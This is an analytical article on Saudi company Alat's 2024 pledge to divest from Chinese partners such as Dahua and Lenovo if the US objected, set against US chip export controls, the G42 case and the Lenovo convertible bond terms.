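# Alat's 2024 pledge to divest from China if the United States asked

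## Alat and the US concern about Chinese access to chips, to early 2024

Alat is a Saudi company that aims to manufacture electronics and industrial goods in the kingdom. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it on 1 February 2024 and chairs it, and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns it. Argaam's *Crown Prince launches PIF's 'Alat'* (2024) lists its seven initial business units, including semiconductors. In May 2024 Amit Midha, then Alat's chief executive, told Bloomberg News that the company would divest from China if its Chinese partnerships became a problem for the United States. The pledge came amid a debate, older than Alat, about whether Gulf states could have both American AI chips and close ties with Chinese technology firms.

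On 20 February 2024 Alat (2024) said it would invest $100 billion by 2030 and announced its first four partners, including the Chinese company Dahua. The business publication MEED reported that Alat also aimed to create 39,000 direct jobs and contribute $9.3 billion to the non-oil economy by 2030. Midha had come from the American computer maker Dell, where he was president for Asia Pacific and Japan. By May Alat had nine business units and had moved into electrification and AI infrastructure.

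Alat needed the United States most for the semiconductor part of this plan. American companies design the leading AI chips and supply much of the software and machinery that chip factories use. US export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers, can also cover advanced chips made abroad with certain American technology or software. A Saudi plant that made advanced AI chips this way would have needed a US licence to sell them to a Chinese company. An American firm would also have needed a licence to send Alat the technology for making them.

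US law was looser for simpler chips. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, the October 2023 US rules on chipmaking equipment applied to China, Macau and countries under an American arms embargo. Saudi Arabia is not under one. Washington's influence over an ordinary Saudi chip factory therefore seems to have been as much political as legal, since American officials could encourage US companies to help or discourage them from doing so.

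### How China could get the chips through the Gulf

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security widened the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It justified them on the grounds that AI models trained on such chips could improve weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A Chinese firm that cannot buy the chips at home has an obvious interest in finding somebody abroad who can buy them.

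The simplest way for chips to reach China is resale, in which a company in a third country buys them legally and ships them on. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to close such channels, particularly in countries with commercial and research ties to China in AI. It also cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through their foreign subsidiaries, but did not offer those reports as evidence that any Gulf buyer had passed chips on.

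Remote use is harder to police, because the chips stay where the seller delivered them. A Chinese company can rent time on a data centre in another country, train its model there and take the model home. The bureau also raised this concern, and had seen reports of Chinese companies using and operating data centres outside China. It did not yet have a general rule against renting out computing power. It asked cloud companies how they might recognise a customer who was training a large model with dangerous capabilities, and what further regulation would be workable.

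Chinese engineers could also pick up American know-how by sharing a factory with an American partner or working for the Saudi owner, and customs inspections would not catch this. There is less official evidence of US concern about this route. The October 2023 rule did not apply the new chip licence requirement to "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, but the bureau asked companies what would happen if it did. The suspicion came more from outside observers. Semafor reported the view that Chinese researchers and students were going to Gulf universities partly to get round the chip controls. Midha later said that Washington had asked Alat to keep its manufacturing and supply chains separate, which would make sense if officials were concerned about shared factories, though this is his account and not theirs.

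Of these routes, American officials had publicly named resale, purchases by subsidiaries and remote use. The Bloomberg story on Midha, which TIME republished, described a US worry that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could become "conduits" to technology that Chinese firms could not buy directly. Data centres were a prominent part of that worry by the end of May 2024, when *US Officials Rein In AI Chip Sales to Middle East* (Hawkins and King, 2024) listed Chinese companies' possible use of data centres in the Middle East among the subjects of a national security review.

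### The chip licensing rules of 2023

Washington first extended the licence requirement to the region by writing to the chipmakers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, disclosed in a filing of 28 August 2023 that the US government had told it to seek licences for some sales of its A100 and H100 chips to some Middle Eastern countries. Inquirer Business (2023) quotes a Reuters source as saying that Nvidia's rival AMD received a similar letter. In response to the resulting headlines, the Commerce Department said that it "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East" (Al-Monitor, 2023). That statement is compatible with the licence requirement, which lets the government refuse a sale but does not itself block one.

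The general rule followed on 25 October 2023 and took effect on 17 November. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced "China and Macau" with a much longer list of destinations, drawn from the existing country groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (arms embargoes). Countries that were also in groups A:5 or A:6, which contain closer US partners, were exempt. The law firms Squire Patton Boggs (2023) and ArentFox Schiff both include Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman in their lists of affected countries.

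The bureau defined the controlled chips by two measures. "Total processing performance" is how much arithmetic a chip can do, and "performance density" is that figure divided by the chip's size, so buyers cannot avoid the limit by ordering many small chips instead.

| | Total processing performance | Performance density | Sale to Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | 4,800 or more | any | licence, if for data centres |
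| | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, if for data centres |
| Lower tier | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | licence exception available |
| | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | licence exception available |

The exception in the lower tier let a company ship chips against a written purchase order if they were not for military use and no other restriction applied. Sellers had to notify the bureau before using the exception for shipments to China, but not for shipments to Saudi Arabia.

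Even in the upper tier, the bureau said it would presume approval for countries such as Saudi Arabia. It would presume denial only if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country, as with a Chinese cloud company's branch in Riyadh. Chinese suppliers or a Chinese minority shareholder did not by themselves change the presumption, so the written rule did not require a company like Alat to give up its Chinese partners.

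In practice, licensing was less generous than the presumption. Hawkins and King reported on 30 May 2024 that officials had slowed licensing of large AI chip shipments to the Middle East during the security review. Regardless of the rule, a buyer that wanted thousands of chips had reason to care what US officials thought of its partners.

### The worry at KAUST

By October 2023, researchers at the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), Saudi Arabia's leading research university, already feared that collaborating with Chinese institutions would prevent the university from getting the American chips for its new supercomputer, Shaheen III. *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* (Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues, 2023), a Financial Times article published that month, reported that KAUST mathematician Jinchao Xu had launched AceGPT, an Arabic-focused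 language model, with two institutions in Shenzhen. A person with knowledge of the matter said many of Xu's colleagues had raised their concern with the university's leadership.

KAUST had a lot to lose, because it expected Shaheen III to have 20 times the computing power of its predecessor and, according to DW, expected to receive 3,000 H100 chips by the end of 2023. It also had deep ties to China, with Chinese nationals making up 20 per cent of its students and 34 per cent of its postdoctoral researchers.

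KAUST replied that AceGPT was one professor's project and had not run on its existing supercomputer. It said that only its own system administrators and staff of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the American contractor, would have physical and system access to Shaheen III, and that outside collaborators would face strict controls. KAUST was offering to continue the Chinese work while restricting access to the supercomputer. A year later its new president, Edward Byrne, went further and signalled that KAUST would cut ties with China if those ties put its access to American chips at risk, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*.

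### G42 makes its choice

The closest example for Gulf companies was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan. It worked with Microsoft and OpenAI, but it also bought servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that the United States had already blacklisted. G42 had dealings with the Chinese genetics company BGI, and in March 2023 it bought a stake worth at least $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

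In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American security officials had warned G42 and Emirati intelligence about these links. *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) summarised the fears that China was using the relationship for espionage and might gain access to advanced AI technology and Americans' genetic data through G42. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company had always handled data carefully.

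G42 conceded within weeks. In early December Xiao told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, because it had to choose a side. Al-Monitor (2023) reported that the motive was to keep access to US-made chips. Xiao spoke of an "impression" that the company was getting from the US government and G42's American partners, which sounds more like pressure in private talks than a formal order. Xiao also gave the paper a commercial reason, saying that the Chinese partners were "not leaders in this domain".

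This first promise covered only purchases, and G42 still held its ByteDance stake. In February 2024, its $10 billion technology fund, 42XFund, announced that it had "divested from all its investments in China", as quoted by the Middle East Institute. Al-Monitor (2024) confirmed that G42 had also sold the ByteDance stake.

In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 after what it called "close consultation" with both governments. According to Bloomberg's account in TIME, Washington had asked G42 to divest from Chinese technology in exchange for continued access to American AI systems, and that agreement "paved the way" for the investment. In June, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, publicly called the deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, Fortune (2024) reported.

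G42 had therefore given up much more than the October rule required of a buyer headquartered in Abu Dhabi, and had received more than a chip licence in return. For a Saudi company that had Chinese partners and hoped to get American technology, G42's deal was both a warning and a fairly attractive offer.

### What Washington reportedly asked of the Saudis

In the spring of 2024 the United States and Saudi Arabia were negotiating a defence pact. *US and Saudis near defense pact meant to reshape Middle East*, a Bloomberg story carried by ArcaMax, described an agreement that would give the kingdom security guarantees and open a path to diplomatic relations with Israel, if Israel ended the war in Gaza. The story also said that, as part of the bargaining, US officials had told their Saudi counterparts to choose between Chinese and American technology as they built up a semiconductor industry. If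 the kingdom kept Chinese technology, it could not expect American help in developing chips and AI at home.

Other accounts were milder. The news service Enterprise, summarising the Bloomberg and Guardian reports of 1 May, described an AI agreement under which Saudi Arabia would "limit" its use of some Chinese technology and gain American cooperation in AI and quantum computing. Later that month, The New Arab, in *White House: US and Saudi Arabia close to deal on defence pact*, expected the pact to stop Saudi purchases of Chinese arms and restrict Chinese investment in the kingdom.

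A limit on some technology would have restricted Alat much less than a choice between two suppliers, because Alat could have accepted a limit and kept most of its Chinese partners. Bloomberg's sources for the pact talks were anonymous, and none of these reports quotes an American official stating the demand. Quite possibly, the negotiators had not decided how much separation from China they wanted. Bloomberg published its interview with Midha on 8 May, a week after its report on the talks.

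## What Midha said in 2024 and what it committed Alat to

### From compliance to divestment

Midha had to defend a Chinese partnership within weeks of taking the job. On 20 February 2024, at an event in Riyadh, Alat announced a joint venture with Dahua, one of China's largest makers of surveillance equipment. Dahua was already on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. According to The Mainstream's *Saudi fund-backed firm, Alat, collaborates with a Chinese surveillance maker Dahua*, Midha was asked whether Alat had reservations about working with a company under US sanctions. He replied, roughly, that Dahua was number two in the world in its field, that Alat had tested its technology and liked it, and that Alat would follow the rules because Saudis wanted to be dependable. The article rewrites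 an earlier news report, so his exact words may have been different.

Other accounts from the same week are consistent with this one. Al-Monitor's *Saudi tech giant expands investments into China, AI* (2024) quotes a prepared statement in which Midha said that Dahua's mission "coincides well with our goal" of making technology in the kingdom. Alat's press release described the venture as a "secure and compliant" business. According to the South China Morning Post's *Saudi Arabia’s US$100 billion investment firm Alat piles into SoftBank and Dahua*, Midha also said in an interview that Alat would be "fully compliant" with US sanctions and would not begin with the most advanced types of chips.

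These promises committed Alat to little. The Entity List restricts what companies may supply to Dahua, but it does not forbid a Saudi company from owning a factory jointly with Dahua. Alat could comply by keeping controlled American goods out of the venture or by getting a licence for them.

Midha went further in May, while in California for the Milken Institute Global Conference. *Trade in the Age of Deglobalization* (Milken Institute, 2024) lists him as a speaker on a 7 May panel whose topics included how regulators scrutinise cross-border technology deals. On the sidelines of the conference, he told Bloomberg News that the requests so far had been "to keep manufacturing and supply chains completely separate". If Washington came to see the Chinese partnerships as a problem, he said, "we will divest". He gave a commercial reason, calling the United States "the number one partner for us"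 and the leading market for AI and chips. He also expected to announce two American partners by the end of June.

In February Midha promised to do what US law required, and in May he offered to give up even legal Chinese partnerships if they troubled the US government enough. The audience may explain some of the difference, since he was presenting a Chinese partner in Riyadh in February and looking for American partners in California in May.

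### One interview, several versions

The published accounts of the May statement all seem to go back to the Bloomberg interview. TIME, the South China Morning Post and The Japan Times ran Bloomberg's own story. The Financial Times mentioned the remark on 31 May, late in an article by Eleanor Olcott about a different Saudi investment. The article's text, reposted on the blog Wildcats and Black Sheep as *Saudi Fund Invests In China Effort To Create Rival To OpenAI*, attributes the remark to Bloomberg. A search found no separate Financial Times interview with Midha, so the article does not independently confirm what he said. Bloomberg's story leaves out the question he was answering, which might have shown whether he had prepared the offer or improvised it.

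The remark changed as other outlets retold it. Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia’s $100 Billion AI Fund Will Divest China If US Asks* (2024) says in its headline that the fund would divest, but in its first sentence that Saudi Arabia would. The Circuit's *Alat willing to cut China ties to win U.S. trust, CEO says* also attributes the commitment to the country. Tsai and Chen's *Alat fund of Saudi Arabia poised to cut China ties* attributes it to Alat but describes a broader commitment.

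| Account | Who would act | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midha's quoted words | "we" | partnerships "become a problem for the US" | "divest" |
| Bloomberg, headline | Alat | the US asks | divest |
| Bloomberg, first sentence | Saudi Arabia | the US asks | divest |
| Financial Times, in Wildcats and Black Sheep | Midha | somebody forces him | "divest" |
| The Circuit | Saudi Arabia | Washington asks | sell its China holdings |
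| Tsai and Chen | Alat | working with China raises US concerns | end those relations |

The differences in the condition matter most. A partnership can be a problem for Washington before any official asks Alat to end it, and an official can ask without having the power to force Alat to comply. As the Financial Times worded it, the pledge commits Alat to almost nothing, since a company that is forced to divest has no choice. Midha's own wording commits Alat to more, and it is the best evidence of what he meant.

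### When would a partnership become "a problem"?

Midha did not say who would decide that a partnership had become a problem. The Commerce Department, the White House, Congress and an American company with doubts about sharing a supplier could all plausibly claim to speak for "the US", and they often disagree. In practice, Alat and its owner would therefore have made the decision.

The Dahua venture shows how much discretion the pledge left Alat. By May 2024 the United States had put Dahua on the Entity List and barred imports of its technology, and Al-Monitor reported that the Biden administration had linked that technology to the abuse of China's Uighur minority. Dahua was already a problem for the US in the ordinary sense, yet Midha spoke of the problem as something that might arise later. He must have meant a US objection to Alat's partnership itself, not just to the Chinese partner.

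Even on that reading, the condition may have been nearly met. The same Bloomberg story repeated the reported US demand that the Saudis choose between Chinese and American technology, which is hard to reconcile with Midha's statement that the requests so far were only for separation. US officials may have presented that choice to Saudi ministers as a bargaining position while making a narrower request of Alat, or Midha may have described the talks in a way that suited a company with Chinese partners. He did not say who had made the requests, and the story quotes no American official confirming them.

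The pledge also lacked the details an outsider would need to check it. Midha set no deadline for a sale, named no Chinese company, and did not promise to stop making new Chinese investments in the meantime. No published agreement with the US government accompanied the remark. Three weeks later, Alat agreed to lend $2 billion to the Chinese computer maker Lenovo through convertible bonds, which a lender may exchange for shares. The loan was consistent with Midha's exact words, but it was an odd step for a company that expected to have to sell.

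### Separating, ceasing to buy and selling

Suppose Alat makes servers with an American company and cameras with a Chinese one. To separate the supply chains, it would keep working with both but use different buildings, parts and data for each business, so that American technology did not reach the Chinese partner. To stop buying from Chinese suppliers, it would have to find other sources for any Chinese components in its products, including the servers. To divest, it would give up its investment in the camera business, but it could still buy cameras or parts from the Chinese company.

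Separation was the only thing Midha said Washington had already requested. His sentence makes more sense if he meant keeping Chinese and American work apart, because he goes on in it to treat the Chinese partnerships as still in place and acceptable for now. Tsai and Chen took him to mean separation from China altogether, which would come close to ending Chinese purchases. His wording is loose enough to allow that reading.

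In his reported statements from February and May, Midha did not promise to drop Chinese suppliers. His February promises were about obeying the rules, and "divest" usually refers to investments. G42's first promise, by contrast, was about Chinese hardware suppliers, as Confino reported. A later Saudi promise was also more specific. In October 2025, Tareq Amin, the head of the state-backed AI company Humain, said his company would not buy equipment from Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). An American official could check Amin's promise against Humain's purchase orders but had no equivalent way to check Midha's.

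Divestment is complicated for a company that builds factories. The South China Morning Post reported that Alat would own most of the Dahua venture. If Alat sold its majority stake, the Saudi factory would still exist and might end up under Dahua's full control, which would do little to reassure the United States. Buying out Dahua would remove the Chinese owner, but Alat would be investing more in the business and might still depend on Dahua's designs. Midha probably meant that Alat would end the partnership in some way, but he did not say how or who would bear the cost.

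### Did he speak for Saudi Arabia?

The case for reading the remark as national policy rests mainly on Alat's ownership. The crown prince, who is also the kingdom's prime minister, chairs both PIF and Alat. Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia Sets Up Industrial Robotics Facility With SoftBank* describes Alat as a vehicle for investing in industrial firms the kingdom wants to attract. The chief executive of such a company would be taking a risk if he publicly offered Washington something his chairman opposed. Midha also said "the partnerships with China" rather than "our partnerships", and he said it during talks between the two governments.

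But "we" in Midha's quotation most naturally means Alat. He ran a manufacturing company and, in these accounts, held no government post. The requests he described concerned factories and supply chains, which were Alat's business. The quotation doesn't mention the kingdom's other Chinese investments, and he had no evident authority to sell them. The South China Morning Post headline, *Saudi Arabia AI fund Alat would divest from China if US asked*, is more accurate than the article's first sentence, which says the country would divest.

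### Prosperity7 and Zhipu

Another Saudi state investor was backing Chinese AI at about the same time. The Financial Times article that repeated Midha's remark was mainly about Prosperity7, the state oil company Aramco's $3 billion venture capital fund. The fund had joined a financing round of roughly $400 million that valued Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models, at about $3 billion. Gulf News' *Aramco-owned Saudi fund joins $400 million financing for China AI firm Zhipu* called Prosperity7 the first known foreign firm to back a major Chinese generative AI company.

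Prosperity7 was a minority investor in the $400 million round. Neither the Financial Times nor Zawya, which summarised its report, gives the size of the fund's contribution. The information came from anonymous sources. Prosperity7 and Zhipu did not respond to the Financial Times, and Zhipu declined to comment to Gulf News.

Even a small stake in Zhipu was politically awkward because the company was trying to build a Chinese rival to OpenAI and already had money from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent and from a Chinese state pension fund. A person close to Prosperity7 told the Financial Times, "The Saudis don't want Silicon Valley dominating this industry." Midha had told Bloomberg almost the opposite a few weeks earlier, putting the American market first.

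The investment did not break Midha's pledge, because Prosperity7 belonged to Aramco, not Alat. But it is evidence that he was not announcing a policy for the whole kingdom. If there was such a policy, Aramco's fund either did not know of it or thought the US would not object to a stake in one of China's leading AI developers.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List, a step that The Standard's *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push* mentions. The listing restricted exports to Zhipu but did not require foreign shareholders to sell. A promise like Midha's would have mattered in this kind of case, where Washington objects to a Chinese company but the law lets a Saudi investor keep its stake. The Standard also reported that Zhipu was supplying AI systems to governments and state-owned enterprises in several countries, including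 Saudi Arabia.

### Schwartz's prediction

Olivia Schwartz, then a Harvard law student, makes the fullest argument that the kingdom would nevertheless side with Washington. In *Thicker Than Artificial Intelligence* (Harvard Business Law Review, 2025), Schwartz predicts that Saudi Arabia will abandon Chinese AI to appease the United States.

Schwartz's argument rests partly on Executive Order 14105, which President Biden signed in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips. The order binds "United States persons", so it does not directly stop a Saudi fund from buying shares in a Chinese company. Schwartz suggests that Washington could reach Saudi investors through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. PIF had large American holdings to protect, including a $3.5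 billion investment in Uber and a majority stake in the electric-car maker Lucid. She also thinks the order could obstruct American technology companies that want to work in Saudi Arabia.

The legal argument seems stretched. CFIUS can block or put conditions on a Saudi purchase of an American company, but it can't make a Saudi fund sell shares in Zhipu. At most, it could count those shares against the fund the next time it wanted to buy something in the United States. That would still give Washington useful leverage, which would work through bargaining, much as the pressure on G42 did.

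Schwartz argues that Saudi rulers have always put Saudi interests first. During the Second World War, King Ibn Saud bought arms from the Axis powers but would not help Hitler with a coup against the British in Baghdad, because his people depended on British food. She expects the same calculation now. The kingdom wants American protection against Iran and help with a civilian nuclear programme, and will not give these up for Chinese AI.

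The history could equally support a different prediction. Ibn Saud dealt with both sides for as long as he could and refused one only when a particular request threatened something he needed. A government following his example would keep its Chinese partners until Washington made a specific demand, and would then concede as little as possible. Schwartz acknowledges the Saudi record of hedging but gives it too little weight.

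She is also inconsistent about Midha. In her opening summary, she describes the offer as one that Saudi Arabia itself "has announced". Later she calls his sentiment "nice" and finds "no indication that he speaks for the PIF more generally". The later passage is more careful. She also asks whether the Saudis would still divest if China became the leading market for AI and chips. That is a fair question, because Midha had justified the offer by citing America's lead.

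Events since then have only partly supported her. Humain's promise about Huawei shows that a Saudi company would give up a major Chinese supplier to get American chips. But in September 2026 companies announced many deals to bring Chinese AI models, data centres, laptops and robotaxis to the kingdom, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026), and a senior Saudi official promised even closer ties with China.

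## Alat's Chinese partners before and after the pledge

When Midha offered to divest in May 2024, Alat's best-known Chinese partner was Dahua, a surveillance company on the Entity List. Later that month, Alat added a bigger partner, Lenovo, the world's largest maker of personal computers. Alat would own most of the Dahua venture but would only lend to Lenovo, so divesting would have meant different things for the two.

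### The Dahua joint venture

Dahua (2024) said that the joint venture, Alat AIVisio Technology, would build Dahua's first overseas factory. The partners planned to invest a total of $200 million and make cameras and related equipment for city infrastructure and commercial buildings. According to Arab News' *Dahua Technology forms JV with PIF-owned Alat in tech push*, the factory would start with closed-circuit television equipment for specific projects and later add products for ordinary distributors. Dahua expected the factory to speed up deliveries in Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries, and Midha also mentioned selling to international markets.

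Technology in this venture would mostly have moved from China to Saudi Arabia. Dahua had the camera designs and the manufacturing experience, and Alat said the partners would cooperate on technology and testing laboratories. The venture could add to US concerns about chips only if American parts, software or know-how reached Dahua through the factory.

Saudi Arabia's dealings with Dahua did not depend on Alat. The South China Morning Post noted that Dahua had already supplied face scanners for Neom, the government's $500 billion development project. Dahua told Arab News that it would keep its existing sales model.

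### Dahua's two American bans

The United States put Dahua on the Entity List on 9 October 2019, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). Some press accounts give the year as 2022. The bureau listed eight companies that day, including Dahua and its rival Hikvision, along with 20 public security bodies in China's Xinjiang region. It cited human rights and said the listed entities were linked to repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The rule came three years before the controls on AI chips.

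The rule requires a licence to send Dahua anything subject to US export rules, which includes many ordinary American parts as well as advanced chips. For most goods, the bureau's default is to refuse. The requirement applies whenever Dahua is the buyer, recipient or end user. It also covers transfers within a foreign country, so AIVisio would have needed a licence to pass American components to Dahua inside Saudi Arabia.

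It is less certain how far the rule reached the venture itself. The bureau listed Dahua Technology, but not Dahua Europe B.V., the subsidiary that Security Systems News' *Alat and Dahua partner on products and solutions for Saudi Arabia* identifies as Alat's partner. An American supplier might have argued that a sale to AIVisio, which Alat would control, was not a sale to Dahua. That would have been risky, because the supplier would have had to be confident that Dahua was not the real recipient. Dahua was also unlikely to leave the list soon, because the government committee that maintains it can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

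The 2022 date probably comes from a different measure. In November of that year the Federal Communications Commission, which authorises electronic equipment for sale in the United States, adopted rules against approving new Dahua equipment, on national security grounds. Those rules mainly limited what Dahua could sell to Americans. The Entity List mattered more for a factory serving Gulf customers, because it limits what Dahua can buy from American suppliers and so affected which components the factory could use.

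### Did the partners build the factory?

It is unclear whether Alat and Dahua built their factory. A general search found announcements from 2024 but no report that the factory had opened or that the partners had cancelled it. The search did not cover Dahua's annual reports, which might show whether it was built.

The lack of news is weak evidence that the project stalled. New factories usually have an opening ceremony, and Lenovo's Saudi plant has been in the news regularly. But a $200 million camera factory is much less newsworthy, and a Saudi state company had little reason to publicize its work with a partner that the United States had blacklisted.

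### The Lenovo deal

Lenovo and Alat signed their agreement on 28 May 2024, 20 days after Bloomberg published Midha's offer to divest. Companies rarely negotiate a $2 billion investment in three weeks, so Midha was almost certainly in talks with Lenovo when he made the offer.

Lenovo's *Strategic Collaboration with Alat and Proposed Issuance of Convertible Bonds* (2024), a stock exchange filing of 29 May, describes a plan for a regional headquarters in Riyadh and a factory that would initially make PCs and servers. Lenovo's wholly owned subsidiaries would run both. Alat would supply the factory premises and help Lenovo get permits for the headquarters. In a separate agreement, Alat promised to lend Lenovo the $2 billion for three years without interest.

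Lenovo planned to use most of the loan to refinance old debts, not to pay for the factory. Its August 2024 circular to shareholders, *Connected Transaction in Relation to Proposed Issuance of Warrants under Specific Mandate* (2024), allocated about $1.7 billion of the proceeds to refinancing and $280 million to working capital. Lenovo estimated that its expansion in the Middle East and Africa would cost $250 million over three to five years. It planned to cover most of that by selling its chairman, other managers and outside investors warrants, which are rights to buy Lenovo shares later. Lenovo expected the whole package to save it about $110 million a year in interest.

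The loan agreement required clearance from CFIUS, the US government's investment review committee, and neither party could waive this condition. According to the circular, none of the agreement's conditions had been met by 16 August. Lenovo's *Completion Announcement* (2025) states that all of them had been satisfied and that the company had issued the bonds to an Alat subsidiary on 8 January 2025. CFIUS must therefore have cleared the investment between those dates.

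US officials could have stopped the loan but let it through, which is the best available evidence of how they treated one of Alat's Chinese partnerships after the pledge. However, CFIUS was probably concerned with the influence a Saudi investor might gain over Lenovo's American operations. It did not have to decide whether a Saudi state company should build computers with a Chinese one. It may also have attached conditions, which it does not normally publish.

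### What the $2 billion would buy

The May 2024 filing let Alat exchange its bonds for Lenovo shares at HK$10.42 each when they fall due, and fixed the exchange rate at HK$7.8115 to the US dollar. The number of shares follows from two steps:

- $2,000,000,000 × 7.8115 = HK$15,623,000,000
- HK$15,623,000,000 ÷ HK$10.42 = 1,499,328,214 shares

The 1.5 billion shares from the conversion would equal 12.09 per cent of Lenovo's existing total of about 12.4 billion. Because Lenovo would issue new shares for the conversion, Alat would own 10.78 per cent of the enlarged total of 13.9 billion.

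The conversion price falls when Lenovo pays dividends, which compensates the bondholder for payments that only shareholders receive. Bulletin Express' *Lenovo trims convertible bond conversion price to HK$9.37* (2026) reports the most recent cut, effective from 8 August 2026. The last row of the table applies the same arithmetic to the new price, assuming Lenovo has as many shares as in January 2025.

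| Date | Conversion price | Shares for $2 billion | Stake after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | HK$10.42 | 1,499,328,214 | 10.78% |
| January 2025 | HK$10.02 | 1,559,181,636 | 11.17% |
| August 2026 | HK$9.37 | about 1.67 billion | about 11.9% |

Even the largest of these stakes would be well below the 31 per cent of Lenovo that the Chinese company Legend Holdings owned in August 2024.

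By mid-2026 Alat's right to convert its Lenovo bonds into shares had become very valuable. The Standard's *Lenovo plans US2 billion convertible bond sale for debt refinancing buybacks* reported that Lenovo was selling a separate $2 billion issue of convertible bonds. Their conversion price was HK$36.70, or 47.5 per cent above Lenovo's latest share price, which was therefore about HK$24.88. At that share price, Alat could convert its bonds into shares worth about $5.1 billion, based on the HK$9.70 conversion price then in force. Cleary Gottlieb's *Lenovo in $2 Billion Convertible Bond Offering* (2026) says that Lenovo bought back some older bonds due in 2029 at the same time, but Alat's are due in 2028.

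### The plant, the bonds and the board seat in late 2026

Lenovo and Alat broke ground on the factory on 9 February 2025. Xinhua's *Lenovo, Alat break ground on new manufacturing facility in Saudi capital* (2025) describes a 200,000-square-metre factory in a logistics zone near Riyadh's international airport. *Saudi Arabia's Alat Wraps Up USD2 Billion Investment in Lenovo* (Xu, 2025) reports that the original plan was to make several million PCs and servers a year, starting in 2026.

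The schedule has held fairly well, though output will start lower. EnterpriseAM's *First batch of Saudi-made Lenovo devices slated for 2026 release* (2026) reports that Lenovo's regional president, Tarek Alangari, aimed for 2 million devices a year within 18 months to two years. A second phase could raise capacity to 8 million if there is enough demand. Alangari put first-phase investment at more than 2 billion riyals (about $530 million). That is over twice Lenovo's 2024 estimate for its regional expansion, perhaps because it includes the premises that Alat supplies.

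Lenovo showed its first Saudi-made laptop at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh at the end of August 2026. *Lenovo set to begin Saudi production in late 2026* (Hommadi, 2026) described the factory as Lenovo's largest outside China and its first to make laptops, desktops, servers and Motorola smartphones on one site. Large-scale production was due late in the year. It would cover only a limited number of products at first, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah's *"لينوفو" تكشف أول حاسوب محمول مصنع في السعودية* (2026). Two weeks later, Alangari said production of the phones would begin in December, in Al Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تستعد لبدء تصنيع وتصدير هواتف ذكية ديسمبر المقبل* (2026). A news search found no reports from after mid-September, so it is unclear whether large-scale production had started by early December.

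The bonds were still outstanding in July 2026, when Lenovo announced the latest price adjustment. They fall due in January 2028.

The agreement lets Alat nominate one non-executive director, subject to the approval of Lenovo's board, and Midha joined the board in August 2025. He later lost his job at Alat, but that would not by itself have removed him from the board. Alat's nominee serves until the next annual general meeting and must then stand for re-election. That meeting probably took place on 23 July 2026, when Lenovo approved its final dividend. It is not known whether Midha was re-elected, replaced by another Alat nominee or not replaced at all.

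### What divesting from Lenovo would mean

If US officials had told Alat in late 2026 that its partnership with Lenovo was a problem, the quickest way out would have been to sell the bonds to another investor. The bonds do not trade on a stock exchange, but Lenovo and Alat had agreed to make them suitable for Euroclear and Clearstream, the systems through which international investors settle bond trades. Lenovo's published summary of the terms mentions no ban on a sale. Lenovo would have kept the $2 billion and owed it to the buyer instead of Alat. A sale to a Chinese buyer would have replaced a Saudi investor in Lenovo with a Chinese one, which Washington would have been unlikely to want.

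Alat could also wait until January 2028 and get back its $2 billion, without interest. At the June 2026 share price, it would give up more than $3 billion by not converting its bonds into shares. American objections would not entitle it to earlier repayment. A bondholder may demand that only if Lenovo's shares are delisted or stop trading for 30 consecutive trading days, if control of the company changes, or if Lenovo defaults. Lenovo has no right to repay early either, so earlier repayment would require a new agreement between the two companies.

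Converting the bonds and selling the shares would be the most profitable choice if the share price stayed high, but it would also take the longest. The bonds convert only on the maturity date. Alat would then briefly be one of Lenovo's largest shareholders, with about a tenth of the company, and would probably need months to sell its shares without pushing down the price. It would be hard to tell whether Alat was selling to honor its pledge or to take a profit, as an ordinary investor would.

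None of these steps would close the factory. Lenovo's subsidiaries run it, and Lenovo has already received the loan, most of which it earmarked for old debts. Alat might have some leverage as the supplier of the premises, depending on the terms, and the Saudi government could withdraw permits. But using either power to stop the business would go beyond Midha's offer, which was only to divest.

Alat might keep its board seat even after selling the bonds. According to Lenovo's filing, the right to nominate a director lasts while at least half of the bonds "remain outstanding", and the filing does not state that Alat must hold them. The full contract may well be stricter.

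### Two very different partners

Dahua posed much greater legal problems than Lenovo. It had been on the Entity List for more than four years when Alat announced the venture, and American regulators had also restricted its sales. Lenovo does ordinary business in the United States, and Xu lists the country among those where it manufactures. It bought IBM's personal computer business in 2005 and Motorola's phone business in 2014, and American companies had worked with it for years. An American chipmaker that might have refused to share a building with Dahua probably already had Lenovo as a customer.

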